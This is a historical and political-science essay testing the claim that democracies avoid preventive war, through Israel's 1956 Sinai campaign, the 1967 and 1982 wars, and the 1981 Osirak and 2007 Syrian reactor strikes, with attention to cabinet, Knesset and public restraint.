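In *Democracy and Preventive War*, Levy and Gochal (2001) used Israel's decision to attack Egypt in 1956 to test whether democracies fight preventive wars. The case suits this test because Israel was a democracy and began a war against another state. The power shift also had a clear starting date, so historians can compare what Israeli leaders wanted before and after it.

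Levy and Gochal concluded that the preventive motive was necessary for the war but not sufficient. Israel would not have attacked Egypt in 1956 without the Czech deal, but the deal would not have led to war without other conditions. According to Levy, the motive was stronger because Israeli leaders thought a second round of war was inevitable and had failed to obtain weapons from France or the United States. They therefore expected to be worse off if they fought Egypt later.

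The private record supports this reading. According to Shlaim, Dayan had pressed persistently for a "preventive war" since Nasser announced the deal. On the last day at Sèvres, Ben-Gurion wrote in his diary that two considerable powers were about to try to topple Nasser. He thought this was a unique opportunity because "we shall not stand alone against him while he becomes stronger". He was not writing to persuade voters or foreign governments, and the entry plainly shows his fear of a stronger Egypt.

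Mordechai Bar-On, who took notes for the Israeli delegation at Sèvres and later became a historian of the war, also believes the move toward war began in September 1955. According to a Middle East Quarterly review of his book, Ben-Gurion, Sharett and other Israeli leaders shared this view. Sharett's agreement is useful evidence because he had opposed an Israeli attack and had no reason to invent a justification for one.

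Israel's failure to obtain arms, one part of the explanation, fits October 1956 less well than the previous autumn, because France had since supplied it with weapons. In theory, these weapons should have weakened the case for war by improving Israel's prospects if it waited. Ben-Gurion admitted to the Knesset that month that Israel was not as defenceless as it had been at the start of the year, though he insisted that Egypt still had an enormous advantage. Israel also could not yet fly most of its French jets. But the weapons also improved its chances in an immediate war, and Ben-Gurion had made acquiring them a condition for risking one. Arms from an ally can therefore encourage a preventive war as well as make one unnecessary.

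Israel probably also needed allies willing to fight. It did not attack in the autumn of 1955, when the Czech deal was new and the alarm was greatest. A year later Ben-Gurion still rejected every proposal that left Israeli cities without help against Egyptian bombers. He agreed to the war once France promised air cover and Britain promised to bomb Egypt's airfields. The Czech deal helps explain why he wanted to fight Egypt, but the British and French offer explains much better why he did so on 29 October.

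A French nuclear reactor may have been another inducement. At Sèvres, Peres completed an agreement with the French leaders for a reactor at Dimona, in southern Israel. Lahav writes that the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, tied the reactor to Israel's willingness to play the aggressor. Shlaim thinks it was only a bonus, because Peres raised it after Ben-Gurion had decided on war and the two countries had agreed on a small reactor a month earlier. Given Shlaim's chronology, the reactor was probably not decisive, although the wider alliance with France certainly mattered to Ben-Gurion.

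### Other explanations

Ben-Gurion told the Knesset in March 1957 that Israel had acted in self-defence. He said that Jordan and Syria had placed their armies under Egyptian command and that Israel's survival depended on striking first. If he believed that an attack was imminent, the war was preemptive. But Israel had begun discussing a joint attack with France weeks earlier, and at Sèvres Ben-Gurion talked about redrawing borders as well as defending them. Shlaim concludes that Israel faced no serious threat of Egyptian attack, and Egypt's thin defences in Sinai suggest the same.

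An older explanation traces the war to years of border violence. Palestinian fighters and infiltrators crossed into Israel, Israeli troops retaliated, and each raid provoked another. *Israel's way to the 1956 war* attributes versions of this view to Benny Morris, Nadav Safran, Michael Oren and Bar-On himself. It also notes that Israeli doctrine separated "day-to-day security", which covered border incidents, from "basic security", which meant preparing for all-out war. Israel had answered raids with reprisals for years without invading Sinai. The border violence contributed to the war mainly by convincing Israelis that Egypt was hostile and by giving Nasser a reason to buy the weapons that alarmed Israel.

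The closure of the Straits of Tiran was a more specific grievance. Ben-Gurion told the British and French that the straits were Israel's Suez Canal, and that Israel intended to capture them and stay. This explains much about where Israel fought and what it tried to keep, but less about why it went to war, because Israel had been ready to seize the straits in 1955 and then dropped the plan.

Golani's account is harder to reconcile with Levy and Gochal's. Golani describes Dayan, the chief of staff, as looking for a war and using whatever opportunity arose. Dayan tried to provoke one through harsher reprisals, then through the plan to seize the straits, and finally succeeded through the alliance with France. He hoped victory would force Egypt into a peace treaty that would give Israel more defensible borders and ease its water shortage. If Dayan wanted this war anyway, the Czech deal may have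 been an argument for it rather than a cause.

However, Dayan could not take Israel to war without Ben-Gurion, who needed a cabinet majority. Ben-Gurion's proposal to invade Gaza shows that he too was willing to attack before the Czech deal, but that was a smaller operation, and the cabinet rejected it. Dayan's reasoning was also partly preventive, since he wanted to fight before Israel's deterrence wore away. Golani's evidence weakens the claim that the arms deal was strictly necessary, but it does not show that Israel would have invaded Sinai without it.

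At Sèvres, Ben-Gurion presented a plan, which he called "fantastic", to divide Jordan between Israel and Iraq, extend Israel into southern Lebanon and replace Nasser with a pro-Western government. He also asked Britain and France not to oppose Israel's permanent annexation of eastern Sinai, and talked to Mollet about the peninsula's oil. A 2026 essay in Quillette accordingly treats the war as one of three carefully planned Israeli attempts to rearrange the region. But the French politely declined to discuss most of these proposals. Ben-Gurion wanted territory, but he went to war without making the larger plan a condition.

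Laron (2015), in *The Domestic Sources of Israel's Decision to Launch the 1956 Sinai Campaign*, looks for the cause inside Israel. Mass immigration between 1948 and 1951 had produced a severe economic crisis. In response, he argues, Ben-Gurion, the army and the bosses of Mapai, the ruling party, formed a "war coalition" between 1953 and 1956. Their interests differed, but all of them expected to benefit from a war. Laron's best point is that an external threat did not force Israel to attack, since it could have adopted a defensive posture. But the coalition began forming in 1953, so it cannot by itself explain why the war came in 1956 or why Israel waited for foreign air cover.

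If Laron is right, his argument damages Schweller's in a different way. Schweller excused Israel partly because, he said, party politics was largely absent there, but Laron argues that party politics pushed the country towards war.

The preventive motive is the best single explanation of why Israel's leaders wanted to defeat Egypt in 1956 rather than later. Levy hesitates to call the war preventive because this motive was not its only cause.

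### The cabinet, the Knesset and the public

Ben-Gurion committed Israel to war on 24 October, but the cabinet did not vote until 28 October, the day before the attack. In between, he met ministers one by one to win their support, while the army called up reserves. His motion referred only to "an action of several raids", although Britain had demanded a real act of war. The cabinet approved it after a lively debate. Two ministers from Mapam, a left-wing coalition party, voted against it but stayed in the government. They warned that the cabinet was approving a preventive war whose end nobody could foresee.

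Lahav, who studied the constitutional side of the decision, doubts that the cabinet could have said no. Israel could hardly have abandoned a signed agreement with two much larger powers, and few ministers were willing to defy Ben-Gurion. The Knesset had even less influence. Israel had no law on who could start a war, and the prime minister customarily sought the cabinet's approval. Ben-Gurion informed opposition leaders and two members of the Knesset's foreign affairs and security committee, but he gave the full Knesset no chance to stop him.

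The same institutions had restrained Israel in 1955, when the cabinet rejected the invasion of Gaza. The main change was that Ben-Gurion forced Sharett out in June 1956 and replaced him with Golda Meir, a loyal ally. When Meir returned from talks in Paris in September with doubts about the French plan, Ben-Gurion excluded her from the inner circle as well. The cabinet's earlier restraint had depended on one powerful minister whom the prime minister could remove. Sharett's objection was also mainly strategic. He thought war would make Arab acceptance of Israel less likely, an argument that an adviser to a dictator could have made.

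Most Israelis learned about the war after it had begun. The government presented the invasion as a large reprisal for raids from Egypt, and many people seem to have accepted this. The historian Ahron Bregman, quoted in E-International Relations, found that the public saw little difference between the invasion and earlier reprisals. The war was popular, and the street protests that did take place, by both the left and the right, were against the withdrawal from Sinai.

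This is weak support for the idea that democratic voters punish unprovoked attacks, but it does not prove that Israelis approved of preventive war, because their government had told them they were defending themselves. Ben-Gurion took great trouble to avoid appearing aggressive, and so did his ministers, who knew that the United Nations Charter prohibited wars of aggression. They worried chiefly about how foreign governments would react.

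Their worry was justified. President Eisenhower was furious that three friendly governments had deceived him a week before an American election. He threatened to impose sanctions on Israel, end economic aid to it, and remove the tax exemption of the main American Jewish charity that raised money for it. Bass (2015), in *A Surprise Out of Zion*, writes that the whole relationship between the two countries seemed to be at risk. Israel withdrew from Sinai by March 1957 in return for an American guarantee of passage through the Gulf of Aqaba. Ben-Gurion suffered almost no political damage at home. He remained prime minister, and Mapai won more seats in the next election, in 1959, than it had held before the war.

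### Britain and France

Britain and France were democracies too, and their governments evaded scrutiny in much the same way. Mollet and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, kept the agreement from most of their ministers and diplomats. British cabinet minutes described in The Jewish Chronicle show ministers later trying to cover up the collusion. The French constitution required a vote of the National Assembly before a declaration of war, but Mollet asked for support only after he had issued the ultimatum to Egypt. The Assembly gave it by 368 votes to 182. The three democracies kept their plan secret long enough to attack, although George Kennan had argued that a democracy could not keep the secrets a preventive war requires.

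Whether the British and French motives were preventive depends on the definition. Lahav calls theirs a preventive war, aimed at restoring European dominance over Egypt and the Middle East. Both governments thought it better to fight now than later. Eden was determined to stop "another Hitler" from growing powerful, and French politicians spoke of avoiding a second Munich, the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. But neither government feared that Egypt would overtake it militarily. Eden wanted to protect Britain's oil supply and its position in the region, and the French hoped that the Algerian rebellion would collapse without Nasser. On Levy's narrow definition, theirs was mostly a war to recover lost influence rather than a preventive one. Even if the motive had been preventive, Schweller's claim would still hold, because it concerns rivals of comparable strength and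 Egypt was far weaker than either Britain or France.

The political consequences in Britain and France also differed from those in Israel. Eden faced opposition within his own party and government before the fighting began, and he lost office soon after it ended. Mollet fell in June 1957, but French governments rarely lasted long and the war had been popular in France. British opposition gives Schweller's argument some support, because some of it did not depend on the war's outcome. But it did not stop Eden from attacking, and he lost office only after the operation had failed to remove Nasser or take the canal from Egypt.

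## Israel's wars of 1967 and 1982

Israel attacked Egypt again in June 1967, and in June 1982 it invaded Lebanon to fight the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Most writers call the first war preemptive, and Begin's government called the second self-defence, but critics see a preventive motive in both. If both were preventive, Israel started three preventive wars in 26 years, counting 1956, but if neither was, 1956 is the only Israeli war that can refute the absolute claim that democracies never wage preventive war.

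### The crisis of May 1967

Neither Nasser nor Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, was looking for a war in early 1967, according to the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War*. But Israel was threatening Syria over guerrilla raids. According to the Israeli research institute INSS (2018), the head of Israeli military intelligence told reporters on 11 May that Israel might take limited action to topple the Syrian government if the raids continued. At about the same time, Soviet officials wrongly told Nasser that Israel was about to attack Syria. In the CIA's *The Six-Day War* (1967), American analysts thought Israel's threats had probably prompted Nasser to act.

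On 16 May 1967 Nasser asked United Nations peacekeepers to leave Sinai. Within a week he had moved between 50,000 and 80,000 troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Jordan and Iraq then joined Egypt and Syria in a defence pact. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian, Syrian and Jordanian air forces on the ground, and within six days Israel had taken Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

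The Israeli cabinet's 1967 resolution for war stated that the three Arab armies were deployed for "a multi-front attack that threatens Israel's existence". If ministers believed this, they were acting preemptively. Israeli military writers usually describe the war as preemptive. Meir Finkel (2024), a reserve brigadier general, gives 1956 as the country's main example of a preventive war and 1967 as its example of a preemptive attack.

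Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, disputes that Israel's 1967 attack was preemptive. Kurtulus counts an attack as preemptive only if an acute crisis has put both armies on high alert, the two sides have roughly equal offensive strength, and both have offensive weapons that a first strike could destroy. Kurtulus finds rough equality in 1967 but thinks the crisis had eased by June. Egypt had stopped reinforcing Sinai, its best armoured division was in defensive positions, and its vice-president was due in Washington on 7 June. Israel's aircraft were also much safer than Egypt's, because Israel had built concrete shelters for them.

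These points are weaker than they look. Israel itself created part of the calm by sending 30,000 reservists home, perhaps as a ruse, and on 3 June Moshe Dayan, by then defence minister, told reporters that diplomacy deserved a chance. This may have reassured Egypt, but it does not show what Israel feared. Even if its own aircraft are safe, a government that expects an attack can gain by striking first if the enemy's aircraft are vulnerable. Kurtulus's conditions concern the actual military situation, but an Israeli cabinet that wrongly expected an attack would still have been acting preemptively.

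### What Israel's leaders expected

American officials saw little sign of an imminent attack. On 26 May Secretary of State Dean Rusk told President Johnson that Israel had warned that Egypt and Syria were about to strike, but that American intelligence did not confirm it. The History News Network, which quotes his memo, adds that American agencies considered the Egyptian troops in Sinai defensive and put their number at half the Israeli estimate.

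The CIA also expected Israel to win. Robarge (2005), in *CIA Analysis of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War*, recounts that on 23 May the agency told Johnson that Israel could defend itself on all fronts at once, or hold three fronts while attacking on a fourth. Two days later Israel sent Washington a much gloomier estimate by the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service. CIA analysts doubted that Israel would have given the paper to its own leaders. They thought it was "probably a gambit" to obtain weapons and political support.

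A government can expect both to be attacked and to win, so confidence in victory does not rule out preemption. That confidence does cast doubt on the claim that Israel's existence was at stake, which several Israeli generals publicly rejected a few years later. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff in 1967, told Le Monde in 1968 that he did not think Nasser wanted war, and that the two divisions Nasser had sent to Sinai were too few for an offensive. The Palestine Chronicle's *Israel's Attack on Egypt in '67 was not 'Preemptive'* treats this remark as conclusive, but Rabin was talking about the first troops to arrive, and many more followed.

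There is some contrary evidence. The historian Michael Oren maintains that Egypt did decide in late May to attack, but that the Soviet Union talked it out of doing so. Kurtulus points out that no other account mentions such a decision and finds the criticism of Oren convincing. Even if Oren is right, Egypt had dropped the plan more than a week before Israel struck.

Israeli leaders also feared that waiting would worsen their odds, and senior commanders thought the danger grew with every hour. On 1 June an Israeli official complained to the CIA's director, Richard Helms, that Israel had already lost the advantage of surprise by waiting. Brookings' *The CIA's overlooked intelligence victory in the 1967 war* identifies the official as the head of the Mossad. According to a memorandum of 3 June by Robert Ginsburgh, a member of Johnson's National Security Council staff, American planners expected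 Israel to win control of the air over Sinai in one to three days, depending on who struck first, and to drive the Egyptians back across the canal in seven to nine. By this estimate, Israel would win even if Egypt struck first, though attacking first would save it time and aircraft.

The fear of losing deterrence is better evidence of a preventive motive. Kurtulus cites Dayan, Foreign Minister Abba Eban, intelligence chief Aharon Yariv and others who worried that deterrence would collapse in the long term. At the height of the crisis, the government had the army prepare to seize the Gaza Strip as a bargaining chip for reopening the straits, which would be odd if it expected an invasion on several fronts. But on Levy's narrow definition, a loss of deterrence is not by itself a shift in military power. Although Egypt had moved its army closer and gained allies, in the longer run Israel mainly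 stood to lose its reputation for fighting back.

The 1967 war is therefore neither clearly preemptive nor clearly preventive. Eshkol, who went to war reluctantly, resembles the preemptor Levy describes. Dayan and some of the generals seem to have cared at least as much about Israel's later position as about the immediate threat. The war is a poor counterexample to the claim that democracies never wage preventive war, because nobody has shown that Israel would have stayed at peace if it had not expected its military power to decline.

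### Eshkol's delay

The cabinet put off military action on 23 May and sent Eban to Paris, London and Washington. While he was away, the generals persuaded Eshkol that Israel was in immediate danger, and Eshkol considered calling an urgent cabinet meeting to decide on war. But he could hardly attack before Eban had seen Johnson.

A divided cabinet did delay the 1967 war, but American pressure was probably more important. Eshkol later said he would have urged the government to fight if not for messages from Johnson and Rusk. They had warned him that acting alone would be catastrophic, and told him the United States was still preparing an international effort to reopen the straits. By early June American opposition had softened, and Israel attacked. An autocrat who depended on American goodwill would have had the same reason to wait.

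Israeli public opinion pushed Eshkol towards war. The American Spectator's *Six Days, and Forty Years* describes him resisting his generals and much of the public for weeks. On 3 June he was still telling his inner cabinet that "nothing will be settled by a military victory". Two days earlier he had given up the defence ministry to Dayan and formed a government of national unity that included Begin. The broader coalition added ministers who favoured war rather than people who could block it.

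Israelis gave Eshkol little credit for the victory. In a survey on the "man of the year" for 1967, reported in the Israeli journal Azure (2003), 42% chose Rabin, 27% Dayan and 10% Eshkol. Many Israelis thought Eshkol's hesitation had cost lives, whereas Schweller's argument depends on voters punishing leaders who attack too readily.

### Was the invasion of Lebanon preventive?

After Jordan expelled the PLO in the early 1970s, it moved to Lebanon, and by 1982 it controlled most of the country south of Beirut. In July 1981 it fought Israel for two weeks, and its shelling emptied parts of northern Israel before an American envoy arranged a ceasefire. Mandel (1984), in *Israel in 1982*, writes that the ceasefire mostly held along the border, but that Israel accused the PLO of using it to stockpile weapons. The PLO did have a stockpile, from which Israeli troops later removed 62 rocket launchers,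 88 field guns, several hundred tanks and more than 5,600 tons of ammunition.

This arsenal is the main reason to think Israel had a preventive motive. The PLO could make northern Israel unliveable if it kept arming, and Israel could expect to destroy the weapons more easily in 1982 than later.

The PLO, however, was not a rising state. Its rockets increased the harm it could do to Israeli civilians, but more of them would hardly have changed Israel's chance of winning a war, which is what matters in Powell's model. Begin himself said that the PLO did not threaten Israel's existence.

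Israel's aims also went well beyond the rockets. On 24 June Ariel Sharon, the defence minister, told a Knesset committee that a security belt in southern Lebanon was the minimum objective. He also wanted all foreign forces out of the country and a strong Lebanese government that would sign a peace treaty. Israel had armed the Phalangists for years. Bashir Gemayel, the leader of this Christian militia, won Lebanon's presidential election that August. In May the head of military intelligence had named the coming election as one reason to expect sharp changes in the region. The election explains the timing of the invasion at least as well as the PLO's stockpile does. A government that hopes to remake its neighbour's politics is acting from strength and has little in common with the declining state described in preventive war theory.

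The immediate trigger for the 1982 invasion was an attack on Israel's ambassador in London, Shlomo Argov, on 3 June. The gunmen belonged to a Palestinian faction hostile to the PLO, but Israel bombed PLO positions in Lebanon, and the PLO shelled northern Israel in return. The cabinet approved the invasion on the evening of 5 June. The Correlates of War project lists an interstate war over Lebanon that year, but between Israel and Syria, which had troops in the country. The Israeli cabinet had resolved not to attack those troops unless they attacked first. Israel probably had a preventive motive against the PLO, but it was one of several, so this is not a clear case of preventive war.

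### What the cabinet approved and what the army did

The 1982 war soon went beyond the limits that ministers had set, as Mandel's account and the Kahan Commission's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry* (1983) show.

| Date in 1982 | Limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 June | The cabinet orders the army to put Galilee out of the PLO's range. Begin tells President Reagan that this means 40 kilometres. | By 10 June Israeli forces are within 15 kilometres of Beirut and have destroyed 21 Syrian missile batteries. |
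| 15 June | The cabinet decides that Israeli troops will not enter West Beirut. | On 4 August they advance about 300 metres into it. |
| 12 August | Begin forbids further advances or air attacks there without his approval and, if need be, the cabinet's. | On 14 September Begin, Sharon and the chief of staff order the army into West Beirut. The cabinet meets two days later. |

It is not clear how far Sharon deceived his colleagues. Begin insisted in June that the cabinet had taken explicit decisions on everything, and Sharon could cite a resolution allowing some advances around Beirut in response to PLO ceasefire violations. But on 12 August, after an 11-hour bombardment that reportedly killed about 300 people, several ministers accused Sharon of exceeding his instructions. Deputy prime minister David Levy said it was "intolerable" to learn of major operations from the media.

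The cabinet eventually regained some control. In October, four months into the war, a tied vote stopped a strike in northern Lebanon that both Begin and Sharon wanted. Ministers had found it hard to refuse each further step because Sharon could present it as protection for soldiers already in the field.

Parliament and the public had supported the invasion at first. On 8 June the Knesset rejected a no-confidence motion by 94 votes to 3, and the leaders of Labor, the main opposition party, backed the 40-kilometre aim. In a poll taken during the third week, 93% of Jewish adults thought the operation at least partly justified. Begin's popularity had risen by 11 points since May.

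This consensus broke when the army reached Beirut. On 29 June the Knesset voted by only 60 to 47 to endorse the government's terms for ending the siege. Peace Now, a protest movement that had kept quiet during the first days of fighting, drew about 100,000 people to a rally in Tel Aviv on 3 July, but a rally supporting the government drew twice as many two weeks later. Colonel Eli Geva, the army's youngest brigade commander, asked to give up his command because he opposed an assault on West Beirut.

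To explain this sequence, Katz (2017) argues in *When Democracies Choose War* that most citizens know little about foreign affairs, so public opinion becomes influential only when prominent people challenge the leader's case for war. In 1982 Labor's leaders accepted the decision to invade and later challenged the war's wider aims. If Katz is right, an opposition that supports a war at the start removes the main domestic restraint on starting it.

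### Begin's defence of wars of choice

Israelis had long told themselves that their country fought only when it had no alternative. Some critics of the Lebanon war argued that a government had no right to send soldiers to their deaths when it did have one. Their argument is close to the moral restraint that Schweller described, which suggests that he was wrong to think this restraint largely absent from Israel.

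Begin answered the critics in a speech at the National Defense College on 8 August 1982. He said Israel had no alternative in its war of independence, the war of attrition and the war of 1973, but had a choice in 1956, 1967 and 1982. He said Egypt's troop concentrations in 1967 "do not prove that Nasser was really about to attack us". Begin had sat in the 1967 cabinet that decided on war, so this is important testimony against the view that the war was preemptive. But he had an interest in comparing his own war to a famous victory, and he still called the 1967 war self-defence.

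Part of his argument was preventive. He began by claiming that a French attack when Germany entered the Rhineland in March 1936 would have prevented the Second World War. He then counted the Israeli dead in the wars without an alternative, including 6,000 in the war of independence and 2,297 in 1973. He implied that a government that waits until it has no choice will lose more lives.

Yet he did not describe a shift in power. He attributed the 1956 war to Palestinian raids, without mentioning Egypt's Soviet weapons, and the 1982 war to attacks on civilians. He even said that no neighbouring country was capable of attacking Israel. The term "war of choice" is broader than "preventive war", since a government may choose to fight for many reasons other than fear of decline.

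The speech is better evidence about domestic politics. It shows that an elected prime minister thought he could tell his citizens, during a war and when victory looked close, that he had chosen to start it. By June 1983, with Israeli troops still in Lebanon and the opposition demanding an inquiry, he had changed his emphasis. According to the Begin Center's *The Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry* (1983), he told the Knesset that the northern towns of Kiryat Shmona and Nahariya had been in danger of destruction.

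### The massacre, the inquiry and Begin's resignation

On 14 September 1982 a bomb killed Gemayel, and Israeli troops entered West Beirut. The army let Phalangist fighters into the Palestinian refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila, where they massacred hundreds of civilians over the next few days. On 25 September an estimated 400,000 people, about a tenth of Israel's population, gathered in Tel Aviv to demand a judicial inquiry and the resignations of Begin and Sharon. The government had resisted an inquiry but agreed to one three days later.

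The commission, led by Supreme Court president Yitzhak Kahan, found that no Israeli was directly responsible for the massacre. It held Sharon responsible for ignoring the danger of revenge when he approved the Phalangists' entry, and recommended that he resign. The cabinet accepted the recommendations 16 to 1, with Sharon opposed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Israelis questioning effect of censuring military leaders*. Sharon lost the defence ministry but stayed in the cabinet without portfolio, and became prime minister in 2001.

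No Israeli leader had suffered anything comparable after 1956 or 1967. But the commission's remit excluded the decision to go to war, and in June 1983 the Knesset voted 56–50 against a judicial inquiry into the government's handling of the war (*Inquiry into Lebanon war blocked by Israeli Knesset*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1983).

Begin announced his resignation on 28 August 1983. His only explanation was "I am no longer able", according to the Begin Center's *Menachem Begin announced his resignation as prime minister*. His biographer Amos Perlmutter, in JTA's *Special Interview Begin Resigned Because He Broke Under Pressure Biographer Claims*, blamed the strain of the war and the massacre. Demonstrators had kept a daily count of dead soldiers outside his residence, according to The Times of Israel's *War gave first Likud PM 'terrible depression'*. But he also had a weak heart and suffered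 from depression, and his wife had died the previous November. His party, Likud, kept the premiership until the 1984 election, in which both Likud and Labor lost seats. Triple-digit inflation had given voters another reason to be angry.

The 1982 Lebanon war is the clearest case of Israelis punishing their leaders over a war that Israel started, but the punishment came too late to prevent the invasion. In June 1982 Begin and Sharon had little reason to expect punishment, and early polls suggest that they would have gained politically if the army had stopped 40 kilometres into Lebanon.

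The memory of a war with heavy losses might still restrain later governments. Finkel reports that Israeli leaders considered preventive wars against Hamas in Gaza and Hezbollah in Lebanon in the 2010s and rejected them. In December 2016, for example, the defence minister, Avigdor Lieberman, proposed a surprise attack on Hamas, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu refused. A usual argument against such wars was that the government would have to justify the casualties to Israelis. Finkel attributes the caution mainly to Israel's disappointing war against Hezbollah in 2006, doubts about foreign support and a belief that Hamas did not want a large war. Domestic restraint was therefore only part of the explanation, and Israel's leaders also thought limited strikes were an alternative with smaller losses.

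## Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, and on 6 September 2007 they destroyed another in eastern Syria. The motive was preventive both times, since Israel's leaders wanted to stop an enemy from getting nuclear weapons and neither country was close to having one. Neither attack led to a war, so anyone who holds that democracies never start preventive wars can exclude both cases. The question is whether excluding them is a fair reading of the claim or a way to avoid the evidence.

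### Six years of diplomacy and sabotage

Iraq began negotiating with France for a reactor in late 1974. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Iraq wanted a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France agreed to sell it a research reactor, usually called Osirak, that was less suited to making plutonium for bombs. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973 and had never signed an armistice with it.

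Israel first tried to stop the project through diplomacy. Its ministers and ambassadors appealed to French leaders almost every year from 1975 to 1980, and asked the United States to do the same. France developed a low-enriched fuel that would have been useless for weapons, but Iraq refused it, and in 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That July President Carter said the United States would not impose its views on nuclear suppliers such as France.

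Israeli agents also tried sabotage. In April 1979 they set off explosions in a French factory, damaging the reactor's core before it was delivered. Reiter thinks they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme, but the project continued.

### Begin's decision

In late 1977, a few months after taking office, Menachem Begin told his cabinet that Israel must not let a hostile state in the region threaten it with nuclear weapons, a policy later known as the Begin doctrine. The air force began studying a long-range attack the same year. When Ezer Weizman resigned as defence minister in 1980, Begin took over the ministry, so the cabinet no longer had a separate defence minister who could object.

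By October 1980 Begin wanted to bomb the reactor. A majority of the ministers he had asked to study the problem agreed, and the cabinet approved an attack in principle. The Israeli journalist Lilach Shoval reports that the army's archive has since released the government's decision to plan the raid and its deliberations over the date.

Those deliberations lasted months because the government was divided. Some ministers preferred more sabotage to an air raid. Yitzhak Hofi, the head of the Mossad, and Yehoshua Sagi, the head of military intelligence, pressed Begin to call off the raid. The danger seemed less urgent after Iraq invaded Iran in September, because the war had interrupted work on the reactor and Iranian jets had slightly damaged it.

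Begin eventually set the raid for 10 May 1981. Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor party, found out and wrote to him privately, urging him to abandon it. France was electing a president that day, and Peres hoped that François Mitterrand, whom he knew well, would end French help to Iraq if he won. Begin postponed the raid. Mitterrand won, but on 26 May his new foreign minister said that France would honour its existing agreements.

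Peres's letter was the closest the plan came to facing democratic opposition. He thought the raid was a mistake and knew about it four weeks in advance, while he was leading in an election campaign. But he could not criticize Begin's plan publicly without warning Iraq and endangering the pilots.

The election, due on 30 June, probably brought the raid forward. Begin doubted that Peres would order it if Labor won, and he may also have hoped that a success would win votes. The fear of losing the election gave him a reason to act before the vote, whereas in Schweller's theory such fear discourages a leader from attacking.

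Eight F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, destroyed the reactor in under two minutes and returned safely. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, puts the death toll at ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. The raid took the Reagan administration completely by surprise, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* reports that the United Nations Security Council condemned the raid within two weeks and that the International Atomic Energy Agency later suspended technical assistance to Israel.

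The government had planned to say nothing about the raid. In INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, Amos Yadlin, who flew in it and later headed military intelligence, writes that Begin claimed responsibility anyway, apparently because of the election. His party, Likud, had trailed Labor in May but won by 48 seats to 47. It is hard to say how much the raid helped, because the government had also cut taxes and consumers were spending heavily. But there is no sign that voters punished Begin for an unprovoked attack.

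### Why Israel bombed one building

The political scientist Steven Lobell interviewed Israeli officials and commanders about the 1981 decision. He found that Israel's leaders considered Iraq's nuclear programme a threat but felt little pressure to weaken Iraq more generally. They also preferred to gain time, and Lobell sees the raid as another way to delay the programme after they had exhausted sabotage and diplomacy.

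Lobell argues that destroying Iraq's one imported reactor was enough because Iraq depended on it and could not quickly turn its other resources into a bomb. When a rival can easily convert its general strength into military power, he argues, a declining state has reason to attack a much wider range of targets, and may choose invasion and conquest. He applies the same argument to Syria in 2007.

If Lobell is right, Israel chose a strike over a war because of the kind of threat it faced. An autocracy facing the same threat would then have had the same reason to attack only one building, so the small scale of the attack is weak evidence of democratic restraint. Lobell interviewed participants more than thirty years after the raid, when they had every reason to remember it as limited and well judged, but he checked their accounts against earlier statements where he could.

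### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

A leader who attacks preventively has to persuade voters that the attack removed a real danger. Begin said that without the 1981 strike, Saddam would have built "three, four, five bombs" and another Holocaust would have followed.

Reiter argues that the raid did not substantially slow Iraq's progress toward a bomb. Israel estimated that the reactor could make 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the CIA estimated 1 kilogram. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken Iraq less than eight months to make by Israel's estimate and five years by the CIA's. To make one bomb, Iraq would also have had to move radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without inspectors or French technicians noticing. If France had noticed, it could have cut off the fuel. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing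 of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) describes declassified American documents suggesting that the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained the programme.

After Israel's 1981 raid, Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

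In the raid's favour, Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which proved very difficult. Yadlin concedes that bombing a reactor normally delays a nuclear programme by only a few years, but points out that later events, above all the wars in Iraq and Syria, made the delays much longer. Israel could not have counted on those events when it attacked.

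Reiter relies partly on the memoirs of Iraqi scientists, who disagree with one another, and nobody can be sure that France would have cut off the fuel. But he makes a strong case that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much less than Begin claimed. When Israelis voted three weeks later, they could see that the reactor was gone but had no way to judge the delay, because most of the evidence about Iraq's secret programme emerged only after 1991. Voters can hardly deter a futile preventive strike if the evidence against it takes ten years to emerge.

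### Syria in 2007

In 2006 Israeli military intelligence began to suspect that Syria was building a reactor near the eastern city of Deir ez-Zor. The Mossad doubted it until March 2007, when its agents copied files from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. The files included photographs of North Korean workers at the site and of a reactor much like North Korea's. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) and *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022) use interviews with the people involved to reconstruct what followed.

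Prime Minister Ehud Olmert shared the secret with few people. He briefed three former prime ministers one at a time and met most Fridays with a few ministers and security chiefs, who signed secrecy agreements. The security cabinet, a committee of more than a dozen ministers, has to approve any major operation that could lead to war. Olmert told the American government before this committee because, according to Wertman, he thought his ministers were more likely to leak.

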